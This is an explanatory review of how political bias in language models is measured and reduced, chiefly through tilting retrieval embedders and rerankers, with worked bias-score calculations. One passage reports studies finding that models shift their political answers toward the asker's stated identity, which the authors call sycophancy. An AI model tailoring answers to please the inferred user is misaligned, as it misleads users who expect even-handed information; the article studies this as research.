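# Reducing political bias in language models through retrieval, training and output-time methods

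## How a political lean enters an answer and where it can be changed

Political bias in a language model is a systematic slant in its answers toward one political side. A model can be biased without saying anything false, because it can favour one side through the points it picks, the order it puts them in, or the requests it declines. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from very large amounts of text. Most of the chatbots that companies have built on these models lean left of centre on American political questions. Researchers have tried to reduce that lean by changing the text a model is given before it answers, retraining the model, and intervening while it generates an answer.

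Many chatbots no longer answer from training alone, so the documents they read when answering matter more than they used to. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Any slant in an answer about taxes or abortion can then come from the documents, the model or both, and the two can lean in different political directions.

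### One question, from corpus to answer

A user might ask a system, "How does raising the minimum wage affect workers and businesses?" The system has a corpus to search, such as a newspaper archive or part of the web. A separate small model, called an embedder, has already turned every document into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on related subjects close together. It turns the question into a vector too, and the system ranks the documents by how close they are to it. Some systems add a reranker, which reorders or replaces the documents. Software then pastes the top few into a prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer token by token.

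A document ranking can favor one political side even though the similarity calculation behind it doesn't include politics. The corpus may contain more union briefings than trade-association ones, or the embedding model may place the question's wording closer to the way one side writes about wages. A language model with a strong lean may also answer without using the retrieved documents, whichever side they favor.

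Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked such a system almost the same question. It retrieved the closest document from a collection of political texts that included social-media posts, news articles and congressional newsletters. The model then had to choose between saying that a higher minimum wage raises living standards for low-paid workers and saying that it leads to job losses and holds back small firms. When the prompt included a document, it told the model to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT"; otherwise, it told the model only to choose the best answer. If adding a document changes the model's answers, some of the change may therefore come from the instruction to rely on it.

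There are three places to intervene. An operator can change the documents the model receives by editing the corpus, retraining the embedder or adding a reranker. A developer can change the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. Either can leave both alone and change how the model produces the answer, with a prompt, a steering vector (a direction added to the model's internal activations while it writes), a different sampling temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token) or a rewriting step afterwards. The embedder that Kim and colleagues used has 109 million parameters and their largest language model has 405 billion, so retraining the embedder takes far less computing. It also leaves the larger model's writing ability intact, but it has no effect on questions the model answers without documents.

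### The bias score

Comparing these stages takes a common scale, and Kim and colleagues use a simple one. Mark each text twice: *c* is 1 if the text expresses a conservative view and 0 otherwise, and *l* is 1 if it expresses a liberal view and 0 otherwise. The bias score is the average difference over N texts:

b = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − lᵢ)

The score b runs from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). Suppose a model answers ten questions about the minimum wage. Six answers take the liberal side, two take the conservative side, one gives both views and one is a refusal. The answer with both views counts once for each side, which makes three conservative marks and seven liberal marks, so b = (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4.

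The same sum measures bias in every part of the system. The corpus bias, C_b, is the sum over all the documents in the corpus, and it is zero for a corpus of 1,282 liberal and 1,282 conservative documents that Kim and colleagues assembled for one test. The retrieval bias, E_b, is the sum over the documents that the embedder fetches. The model's prior lean, L_b, is the sum over its answers without documents, and the system bias, R_b, is the sum over its answers with documents. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the prior lean was −0.85, the retrieval bias −0.43 and the system bias −0.50. When the researchers varied the embedder, system bias rose roughly linearly with retrieval bias.

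A score of zero is harder to interpret than a score of −0.85. Ten refusals, five liberal and five conservative answers, or ten essays that give both sides would all score zero, but they would not be equally useful to someone who wanted to know about wages. Refusals can also create a slant. If five users ask for the case for a higher minimum wage and five ask for the case against, and the model answers only the first five, the score is −0.5. Each refusal counts as zero, but the score would have been zero overall if the model had written all ten arguments. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that refusing only one side's requests can bias a system as a whole. The political test that Kim and colleagues ran cannot detect refusals, because they read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A and B.

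A moderate average can also conceal strong partisan answers that offset each other. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that this happened often. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that when very small models score near the centre, it is often because their answers barely respond to the content of the question.

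### Where the prior lean comes from

A political lean can enter a chatbot at either of its two training stages, and researchers disagree about which contributes more. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and other text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then teaches it to answer. The model first learns from example dialogues, then people compare answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

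The training text leans left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training sets of three open model families and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining sets, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The post-training sets held less political material (about 2.5% of documents, against 5.4% in pretraining), but it was more lopsided, at 6.28 to one in the example dialogues and 4.46 to one in the preference data. Because most documents are neutral, the measured bias depends heavily on whether they are counted. The main pretraining set of the OLMo 3 model has a bias score of about −0.02 over all the sampled documents and about −0.28 over the political ones alone.

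Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the models' stances, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The base version of OLMo 3 already showed the pattern. However, eight issues is a small sample, and the result does not establish a cause because the researchers did not alter the data to see whether the models' stances would change.

Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the lean mainly to post-training. They gave policy questions from a large American voter survey to three model families before and after that stage. The base models mostly scored near the political centre. The post-trained versions all scored further left, by 1.0 to 3.4 points, which put them close to the strong Democrats. On this scale, the average strong Democrat is near −3 and the average strong Republican is near +4.

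Measurement may explain part of the disagreement, because base models often ramble or ignore the question, which pulls their scores toward zero. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) found that base models looked centrist on political questionnaires but mildly left-leaning on three other measures, including how closely their vocabulary resembled that of Democratic or Republican members of Congress. Noise is still unlikely to explain the whole shift. Aldahoul and colleagues found that their three base models gave much the same answers when the options swapped places, and they dropped a fourth that always chose the first option. Most likely, pretraining text sets the direction of the lean and post-training adds much of its strength, at least on questionnaires.

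A model's political lean can look quite different in free text than in questionnaires. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model's completions were partisan in both directions, calling Medicare for All a disaster in one and abortion access a right in another. The post-trained model responded to the political prompts with neutral summaries and lists of arguments. Tam could still find a direction in its internal activations that separated Republican from Democratic text, which suggests that post-training had muted the partisan signal without removing it. The left lean in questionnaires may therefore be partly due to their format, because a model that must agree or disagree cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides.

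### What the tests measure

A forced-choice test makes the model pick one of two political statements. Questionnaires are similar but use a scale from agreement to disagreement. These two kinds of test produced most of the early findings. In 2023 and 2024 they placed ChatGPT and its contemporaries on the left, and Rozado confirmed this direction for the 2024 generation using four methods. Newer chatbots have since replaced those models, so the scores are now a historical record.

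Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 propositions, four possible answers to each and no neutral option. Of twelve earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten forced the models to choose an answer. When the new experiments did not force a choice, four of the ten models gave no valid answers. In a sample of the invalid replies, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals, so forcing a choice had excluded behaviour that a neutral model might show.

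The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved it further on the chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When Röttger and colleagues asked for blog posts and opinion pieces, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B on 23. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart through all the rewordings of the multiple-choice question, so the direction of their lean was more stable than its size. The researchers recommended tests that resemble real use, many variations of each prompt, and claims limited to the setting tested.

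Later work took up much of this advice. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, put each statement to the models in 30 versions, some of them reversed in meaning, and took statements from the World Values Survey, an established academic instrument, as well as from the Political Compass Test. Their measure also keeps neutral answers in the count. For left-wing statements they subtract the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, do the same for right-wing statements, and halve the difference:

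bias = (bias_right − bias_left)/2

A model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% scores 0.4 on those statements. If it agrees with 20% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, it scores −0.3 on those, and its overall bias is (−0.3 − 0.4)/2 = −0.35. A model that agrees with every statement has an overall bias of zero. Post-trained models were still left of centre, although the Political Compass Test had exaggerated the lean of some, including GPT-3.5.

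Other researchers addressed the wording problem by asking each question in more than one form. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to every statement by sampling 72 versions 30 times each. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses the Political Compass Test but averages over both orders of the answer options. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their prompts and counted a new refusal as a change of answer. Among models that usually took a stance, agreement with the original answers was still about 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some researchers have replaced questionnaires with other tests. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' predicted votes with those of real parties and reports left-leaning or centrist tendencies. In the multi-turn role-play of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven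 of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Rewording a question doesn't change who seems to be asking it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied only the apparent asker across six models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no information about the asker, all six leaned left on three questionnaires. On 500 highly partisan survey questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. Adding one phrase in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican cut that share to 14–43%, while a claim to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

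Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models predict which answer the asker wanted. When no identity was given, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The lean is therefore real under default conditions, but it partly reflects a guess about the audience. The models' uneven response to the two identities supports this less than it appears to, because a model already close to Democratic answers has little room to move further left.

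Paired-prompt tests give a model the same request about opposing political subjects and compare the two answers, without trying to establish what the model "believes". AI companies also use this design to test their own products. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. They score symmetry of tone and framing separately from helpfulness, because a model can look balanced by hedging every answer, or helpful by arguing whatever the user wants. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on symmetry and 76.3% on helpfulness, while Grok 4.1 Fast, the best existing model in the comparison, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The method is still limited because someone has to decide whether the two subjects are really counterparts, and a language model judges the answers. In the main results that judge was GPT-5.5,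 itself one of the models tested, although the ranking held with other judges.

A fact-by-fact comparison measures slant in content instead of tone. The tester lists the facts in the supplied documents, notes which side each one helps, and checks which of them appear in the answer. If the documents contain four findings in favour of a higher minimum wage and four against, and the answer includes all four in favour but only one against, the answer is clearly slanted even though every sentence is true. The result depends on what the tester counts as one fact and whether a small finding weighs as much as a large one.

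Human ratings may not settle which way a text leans, because raters often disagree. When three annotators labelled political documents as left, centre or right for Kim and colleagues, any two of them agreed only 64% of the time on average. The language model that the team used as a judge agreed with the annotators 60% of the time, which makes it nearly as good as a person at this task. This level of disagreement also means that a small difference in bias score between two systems could disappear with another set of raters.

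### What "less biased" can mean

These tests rest on different ideas of a fair answer. On one view, a system is unbiased when it picks each side equally often, which gives a bias score of zero. On another, it must treat matching requests alike, whatever position it takes. On a third, it must report the sources faithfully, and on a fourth, it must agree with the best evidence.

These standards can conflict on the minimum-wage question. If seven of ten retrieved documents predict job losses and three predict higher living standards, ten answers that each followed a different document would score +0.4. Those answers would be faithful to the sources but biased by the standard of equal picks. If the best studies supported the three documents, an accurate system would have to depart from both standards. Reverse-biased retrieval deliberately fetches more documents from the side the model leans away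 from. This can bring the score of the answers to zero while giving the model, and any reader who follows the links, a skewed set of sources.

Fisher and colleagues argue that none of these standards can achieve full neutrality. The idea of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intent behind a design is hard to establish. On the technical side, they add that people write and select the training data, and that a model that is balanced on average can still slant a particular answer. They acknowledge a rival view that anyone who accepts values like tolerance as a basis can be neutral in how they *justify* principles.

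They conclude that developers should choose approximations, and they describe eight. For a single response, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users and topics uniformly, mirror each user's politics, or publish its biases. The eighth is a market of systems with different biases. Every option has drawbacks. Refusal is safe and clear but withholds information that people may need, while presenting all viewpoints can make weak claims seem as credible as strong ones.

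Each approximation of neutrality describes a behaviour, so a model can be tested for it and fail. Fisher and colleagues decided in advance which response suited each kind of question, then tested models of the time. On contested political opinions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, whereas DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave many-sided answers to 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. The researchers set the targets by their own judgement, and GPT-4o, which came out best, also labelled the responses, so the ranking deserves some caution.

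Judging the same chatbot by a different approximation can also reverse the result. A chatbot that answers conservatives like a conservative and progressives like a progressive comes close to mirroring the user, which is one item on the list, but fails at uniform treatment, which is another. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the six models they tested largely behaved this way, and they call the behavior sycophancy.

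## Experiments that change a single retrieved document

Adding any document to a prompt changes more than the prompt's political content, so comparing a model's answers with and without retrieval does not show how much the documents' politics matters. Kim and colleagues therefore kept the language model, questions and corpus fixed and changed only the embedder, so that the system retrieved mostly liberal documents in one run and more conservative ones in another. They found that the slant of the answers changes roughly linearly with the slant of the documents. The slope varies greatly between models, and some models still give left-leaning answers when the documents are balanced.

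### The questions and the documents

The questions come from TwinViews-13k, a dataset that pairs a left-leaning and a right-leaning claim on the same topic. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write one short, general question that both claims in a pair could answer, and then revised the questions by hand. They used 600 questions to train embedders and 200 to test the finished systems. In the test, each question's two claims are the answer options, in random order. TwinViews labels each claim as left or right, so scoring the answers takes no further judgement.

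The test documents came from PolNLI, the collection of political texts in the minimum-wage example. GPT-4o-mini scored each document by answering whether it had a liberal aspect or view and, separately, whether it had a conservative one.

The six language models all date from 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral 7B. The researchers paired each model with 20 embedders, making 120 systems for the test of political bias. They built another 120 for a parallel test of gender bias, in which the model had to name a public figure.

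### How training tilts an embedder

Kim and colleagues started with GTE-base, a general-purpose embedder. For each training question, they searched six collections of web pages, Wikipedia text and debate arguments. They searched each collection three times: with the question alone, with an added instruction to answer from a liberal perspective, and with an added instruction to answer from a conservative perspective. They kept the top three results from each search, which gave up to 54 candidates per question, all more or less on topic. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the candidates by political side. Conservative documents became "positives", which the embedder should place near the question, and liberal documents became "negatives", which it should place further away.

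Contrastive training turns this into a number to minimise. For one question, the loss is

loss = −log [ P / (P + N) ]

Here P is the sum of exp(cos(q, d)/τ) over the conservative documents, and N is the same sum over the liberal ones. The term cos(q, d) is the cosine similarity between the question and document vectors, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity count.

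Suppose one conservative document has a similarity of 0.70 and one liberal document has 0.80, with an illustrative τ of 0.1. P is then about 1,097 and N about 2,981, so the fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The conservative document then ranks first, and because the system retrieves only one document, it replaces the liberal one in the prompt.

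The loss has no term for relevance, so an embedder trained for too long could come to prefer conservative text on any subject. The researchers used two safeguards. One was to train only the last one to four linear layers and leave the earlier ones, which hold more basic features of language, as they were. The other was to train the whole embedder and then average its weights with the original ones:

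θ_merged = (1 − λ) × θ_base + λ × θ_tuned

With λ at 0.3, every weight moves 30% of the way from its original value to its new one. There were ten training setups (four choices of layers, five values of λ and ordinary full training). Running each at two learning rates and three training lengths gave 60 embedders for politics. Another 60 for gender brought the total to 120. Each embedder took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor.

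The team then measured each embedder's lean, and its accuracy on a small set of Wikipedia questions. Light training was enough to reverse the lean with little loss of accuracy, while heavier training reduced accuracy more. They picked 20 of the 60 political embedders, spaced evenly across the range of bias.

One test question was about the role government should play in the move to renewable energy. The original embedder fetched a passage that called for government purchasing to promote clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the claim in favour of public investment. A retrained embedder fetched a Republican text about how well free markets allocate energy, and Llama 8B switched to the free-market claim. Gemma 9B chose the public-investment claim with the same Republican text in its prompt.

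### The linear relation

Kim and colleagues describe the results with one equation:

R_b = s × E_b + L_b + ε

R_b is the system bias and E_b is the retrieval bias. The sensitivity, s, is how much the system bias changes when the retrieval bias changes by one unit. If s is 0.5, raising the retrieval bias from −0.4 to +0.4 raises the answers' bias score by 0.4. L_b is the prior lean, which is the score without any document. The last term, ε, covers any other effects a document has on an answer, for example because it is badly written or off topic.

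When retrieval is balanced, E_b is zero, so the intercept of the line is L_b + ε. It would equal the prior lean only if ε were zero.

The points fell close to a line for all six models. The pattern also held with a second embedder, E5-base-v2, and with Wikipedia passages in place of PolNLI. The paper plots the lines without giving their equations, but two numbers it reports for each model allow a rough reconstruction: the system bias with the original embedder, whose retrieval bias was −0.43, and the retrieval bias at which the system scored zero (E*). For Llama 8B, the two points are (−0.43, −0.50) and (0.40, 0). The slope is 0.50/0.83, or about 0.60, and the intercept is −0.60 × 0.40, or about −0.24. The last two columns of the table repeat this calculation for each model. These values are illustrative, not the published fits.

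| Model | Prior lean (L_b) | System bias with original embedder | E* | Approximate s | Approximate intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 |

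Mistral had a far stronger prior lean than either Gemma model but still shifted more with its documents, so a strong prior lean did not make a model unresponsive. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive because they follow instructions better, including the instruction to use the context. The three Llama models fit that explanation but the two Gemma models do not, although the slope for Gemma 27B is based on a difference of only 0.02 and could easily be wrong.

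### Why liberal documents made liberal models less liberal

In the table, the four strongly liberal models became much less liberal when they received documents from the original embedder, even though those documents were mostly liberal. If ε were zero, the equation would put Llama 8B at 0.60 × (−0.43) − 0.85 = −1.11, which is outside the scale. The measured score was −0.50, so ε must be about +0.61. That is more than twice the size of the documents' contribution, and too large and too consistent across these models to be noise.

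A weighted average makes better sense of the numbers:

R_b ≈ s × E_b + (1 − s) × L_b

In this version, a document partly replaces the prior lean instead of adding to it. Without documents, Llama 8B chose the liberal claim about 92% of the time. Assuming each document took one side, the original embedder's documents were liberal for only about 71% of questions. A model that follows these documents ends up closer to the centre because the documents are less one-sided than the model. Kim and colleagues do not propose this version, but it reproduces all six approximate intercepts to within 0.1, whereas the prior lean alone misses four by more than 0.5.

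Part of the shift may come from the added instruction to answer from the context, but movement toward the centre can also happen without it. In an undated earlier draft, Kim and colleagues asked "What is the answer?" in both conditions, and the liberal models still moved toward zero: Llama 8B from −0.70 to −0.60, Llama 405B from −0.71 to −0.50 and Mistral from −0.79 to −0.68. These three shifts were smaller than in the published version, but the draft also used Wikipedia passages instead of political texts, so the missing instruction may not be the reason.

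### The retrieval bias that brings the score to zero

Setting R_b to zero in the equation gives the retrieval bias that an operator would need:

E* = −intercept / s

Retrieval bias ranges from −1 to +1, so when s is positive, it can bring the model's score to zero only if the intercept's absolute value is no greater than s. Llama 8B meets this condition, with an intercept of about −0.24 and an s of about 0.60. On its approximate line, balanced documents would give a score of −0.24 and purely conservative ones +0.36, and a retrieval bias of 0.40 would give zero. In practice the usable range is narrower, because an embedder can only fetch what the corpus contains. The embedders covered a smaller range of political bias with Wikipedia passages than with PolNLI.

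If every document took one side, an E* of 0.40 would mean that 140 of the 200 test questions came with a conservative document and 60 with a liberal one. Mistral's 0.53 corresponds to 153 and 47, a heavy tilt, while the 0.04 for Llama 405B, the largest Llama, corresponds to 104 and 96, which is almost no tilt. In the gender test, the six optima all lay between 0.32 and 0.38, so one embedder would have suited every model fairly well. In the politics test, they ranged from −0.22 to 0.53, so an operator has to tune the embedder to the model.

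The optimal retrieval bias is about 0.4 for both Llama 8B and Gemma 9B, but for different reasons. Llama 8B has a strong lean and responds to documents, while Gemma 9B has a weak lean and hardly responds to them. Moving the documents' bias from −0.43 to +0.43 shifts Gemma 9B's score by only 0.25.

Kim and colleagues tested four further models and found that no embedder could bring Qwen 2 7B's score to zero, because the model combined a strong liberal lean with very low political sensitivity. For example, suppose a model has an intercept of −0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.2 (invented values). E* would be 2.5, which is impossible, and even retrieving only conservative documents would leave the score at −0.3.

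The optima are reported to two decimal places, but they are less exact than that. Each score averages 200 answers that count as plus or minus one, so the choice of questions alone gives a score near zero a standard error of about 0.07. A measured score of zero is therefore compatible with a true score between −0.14 and +0.14. For Llama 8B, an error of 0.14 in the score would move the estimated optimum by about 0.23. Running 20 embedders doesn't average this error out, because all of them answered the same questions.

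Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that Kim and colleagues identified the unbiased setting using the test questions themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable embedder exists, but not that an operator could pick one in advance. Kim and colleagues concede this and advise choosing the embedder on a validation set whose questions resemble those of real users, with a language model of matching sensitivity.

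### What the tilt costs, and whether it survives a change of corpus

A tilted embedder is useful only if it still finds relevant documents. Kim and colleagues tested this on seven search benchmarks using NDCG@1, which rates the relevance of the top result from 0 to 1. The original embedder scored 0.526. The political embedders that suited each model scored 0.481 for Llama 8B, 0.486 for Mistral, 0.499 for Gemma 9B, 0.503 for Llama 70B and 0.513 for Llama 405B, and the one for Gemma 27B matched the original. Kim and colleagues call these losses minimal, but the loss for Llama 8B is nearly 9%, and the models that needed the most conservative documents generally lost the most. Most of the benchmarks cover subjects such as medicine and finance, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the political documents were still the most relevant ones.

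Two methods that required less compute did worse. One left the embedder unchanged and altered the question's vector by stretching its component in the direction of the embedding of "republican". This could also bring some systems to zero bias, but NDCG@1 fell to between 0.369 and 0.506. The other picked a document at random from the top three or top eight, with closer documents more likely to be picked. It barely changed the retrieval bias, because most of the top eight documents leaned the same way as the first.

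Corpora also change after deployment, as articles are added and removed. To test the effect of such changes, the researchers took the 100 PolNLI documents closest to each question and trimmed them to a balanced corpus of 2,564. They then varied the ratio of liberal to conservative documents and measured the bias in Llama 405B's answers with three embedders: the original, one that gave a bias score near zero on the balanced corpus, and one they had deliberately overtrained. System bias rose linearly with corpus bias for the first two embedders, but the relationship was no longer linear for the overtrained one.

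The embedder that suited the balanced corpus remained the best of the three after small shifts in either direction, which suggests that routine updates would not require a different one. The test did not cover large changes, such as adding a partisan archive, and it used only Llama 405B, the model whose optimum was closest to balanced retrieval.

### A repeat of the experiment without retraining

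Retraining 60 embedders to get 20 useful ones is laborious, and the training can't target an exact bias such as 0.40. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues replaced the training with a reranker. They split the corpus into a liberal half and a conservative half, retrieved the best match from each, and gave the model the conservative document with probability m and the liberal one otherwise. The expected retrieval bias is 2m − 1, so setting m to 0.7 gives an expected bias of 0.40 without changing the embedder's weights.

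System bias changed linearly with retrieval bias in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 200 new TwinViews questions. This supports the linear relation with a different way of changing the documents and a different set of questions. The corpus consisted of the remaining TwinViews statements, which already had political labels and so needed no AI judge. But the statements also looked much like the answer options, which may have made them unusually easy for the models to follow.

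Zhao and colleagues also counted refusals, which change the meaning of some scores. Without a document, Gemma refused 85.5% of the questions and scored −0.145, almost the same as the −0.14 that Kim and colleagues reported for it. Gemma must have chosen the liberal claim on all 29 questions it answered to get that score. With a document, it refused only 8%. Its raw score became slightly more liberal, at −0.20, but its score per answered question moved toward zero, from −1 to about −0.22. Mistral's refusals fell from 73.5% to 0.5%, and its raw score also became more liberal, going from −0.22 to −0.355, while its score per answered question moved from about −0.83 to −0.36. The size of these changes per answered question is uncertain because each model answered a different set of questions with a document than without one. Even so, a prior lean near zero is a poor guide to a model's politics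 without the refusal rate.

### Can a fair retriever leave an unfair system?

Kim and colleagues' central claim is that a neutral retriever may not make the system neutral. Their data support this for some models. At a retrieval bias of zero, the approximate lines give a system bias of −0.29 for Mistral and −0.24 for Llama 8B. The value for Llama 405B is −0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 questions, so balanced retrieval would have been good enough for that model.

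A later test, reported in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026), comes close to measuring this directly. It used a balanced corpus in which the ordinary embedder's retrieval bias was only −0.12. Without documents, Llama 8B scored −0.72 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored −0.80. With one document, they scored −0.30 and −0.32, still well to the left of the retrieved documents. Near-balanced retrieval therefore removed more than half of the lean but left a substantial part. Zhao and colleagues conclude that selecting documents cannot fully correct a strong offset like Qwen's.

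A system can also be fair even with a biased retriever. Gemma 27B scored −0.02 with documents that leaned left by 0.43, because it hardly responded to them. This is a questionable advantage in a system meant to answer from its documents.

Evidence from outside politics supports this. Park and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B questions that each had two correct answers, one a man and one a woman, and sorted the questions into nine topics. The embedder and reranker found the woman's article more often in eight topics, yet the system as a whole favoured the man in four. Disparities in opposite directions also largely cancelled out across topics. The average disparity was −0.0004, while its average size within topics, regardless of direction, was 0.0175, which is small but more than forty times as large. A political score of zero could likewise hide opposite biases on different topics. An embedder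 that shifts answers to the right by a similar amount on every question might correct a model's answers on climate but overcorrect them on policing, and Kim and colleagues report only the total score. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) raises the further concern that, in written answers, a model given one article from each side can still amplify one side's selective framing even when every fact it uses has a source.

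### What the design leaves out

These experiments give the model one document and two options. Using a single document makes the effect easy to measure, but it probably exaggerates the influence of any one text, since most working systems supply several and the position of each also matters. Offering only two options rules out an even-handed reply and makes it easy for the model to copy the document's view. After reading a conservative passage, the model only has to pick the option that matches it, whereas in an essay it could report the passage as one view among others. The slopes in the table therefore describe how models pick a side and may not apply to how they write.

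"Liberal" and "conservative" have their American meanings throughout, and a single scale from one to the other can't represent a libertarian, a Christian democrat or a voter who is left on wages and right on immigration. The models are more than two years old, and companies have since replaced them with far more capable ones. The straight-line pattern has appeared in enough models to be a reasonable first guess for a new one. But the sensitivities and optima varied widely even among models of the same generation, so anyone who wants to use them has to measure them again for each new model.

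A score of zero is also the right target only for questions where either answer is acceptable. Kim and colleagues built their test from such questions, and Zhao and colleagues state that equal frequencies follow from the design of these questions and are not a general requirement.

### The objection that reverse-biased retrieval hides documents

If retrieval were tilted far enough to balance Mistral's answers, about three in four answers would draw on a conservative source. Readers who wanted to check the liberal case would seldom find it in the sources, and a think tank or newspaper whose work was no longer retrieved could still object to being excluded, however balanced the answers were.

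Any system that retrieves a single document leaves others out, and the original embedder already left out conservative texts for roughly seven questions in ten. But the original embedder ranks documents by their similarity to the question, however imperfectly, while the tilted one demotes a document because of its politics, and an operator would have to defend that rule in public.

Zhao and colleagues offer a more principled reply. They argue that fairness in a recommender system concerns how much exposure each item or provider receives, whereas in retrieval-augmented generation it mainly concerns the answer, and the documents are a means to it. This argument works for a system that shows only its answer, but it is much weaker for one that lists its sources, because readers then use the documents directly and publishers compete to be listed. Showing readers a separate, balanced list would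 restore the exposure, but the listed documents would no longer be the ones the answer was based on, so they could not serve as its citations.

The objection is more serious when the tilt is larger. Few readers would notice the difference between 104 conservative documents and 96 liberal ones, the split for Llama 405B. The tilt is large for Mistral, and it grows further as sensitivity falls. The objection is therefore strongest against using documents to offset the bias of a model that barely responds to them. A responsive model avoids most of this problem but carries another risk, because whoever controls its corpus largely controls its answers.

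An operator can avoid part of the dilemma by supplying documents from both sides at once, which a single-document system cannot do. Training the model to lean less would also reduce the tilt needed in retrieval to offset that lean, but an embedder tuned to the old lean would then push the answers too far the other way.

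## Experiments that change several retrieved documents

When a prompt contains several documents, the slant of the answer can depend on how many come from each side and which comes first. Zhao and colleagues' *ReFaRAG* reranker sets the probability m that a single document is conservative (E_b = 2m − 1). Searching each side's corpus separately let it pick a conservative document even when the embedder would have ranked dozens of liberal ones higher. In a follow-up study, they gave each position in the prompt its own probability of holding a conservative document, then built an algorithm, FARO, that chooses and orders documents to keep the answers close to zero bias.

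### One weight for each position

With several documents, a single sensitivity no longer describes a model. Zhao and colleagues use one weight for each position:

R_b = Σ (w_p × E_b^p) + intercept

E_b^p is the average bias of the documents at position p (the p is a label, not a power). The weight w_p is the model's sensitivity to position p when the other positions stay the same. The equation assumes that the documents' effects add together and that no document changes how strongly another counts. Two texts that rebut each other point by point could easily violate the second assumption.

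Suppose a system supplies three documents, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and an intercept of −0.21 (invented values). With balanced documents at every position, the answers would score −0.21. If the operator sets the same retrieval bias E at all three positions, a score of zero requires 0.7 × E = 0.21, so E is 0.30 and m is 0.65. If the operator tilts only the first position, a score of zero requires 0.4 × E = 0.21, so E is 0.525 and m is about 0.76. Tilting only the first position takes fewer conservative documents overall, an average of 1.76 per question instead of 1.95, because that position has the largest weight. Tilting only the third position could not work, since it would take a retrieval bias of 2.1, above the maximum of 1.

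The researchers estimated the weights for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested every combination of a few fixed bias values, using six values per position with two documents, four with three documents and three with five. Each model answered 200 forced-choice political questions for every combination, so the 243 combinations in the five-document grid produced 48,600 answers per model. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the resulting scores to get the weights and the intercept.

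Llama and Gemma responded most to the documents at the start of the prompt, Mistral to those at the start and the end, and Qwen about equally to all of them. The patterns were similar on a second set of political questions. Each document had less influence as the number of documents grew, so the single-document experiments overstate how much one document matters in a prompt with several. Position can also matter when a model writes text instead of choosing an answer. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) warns that the position and length of documents may bias political summaries.

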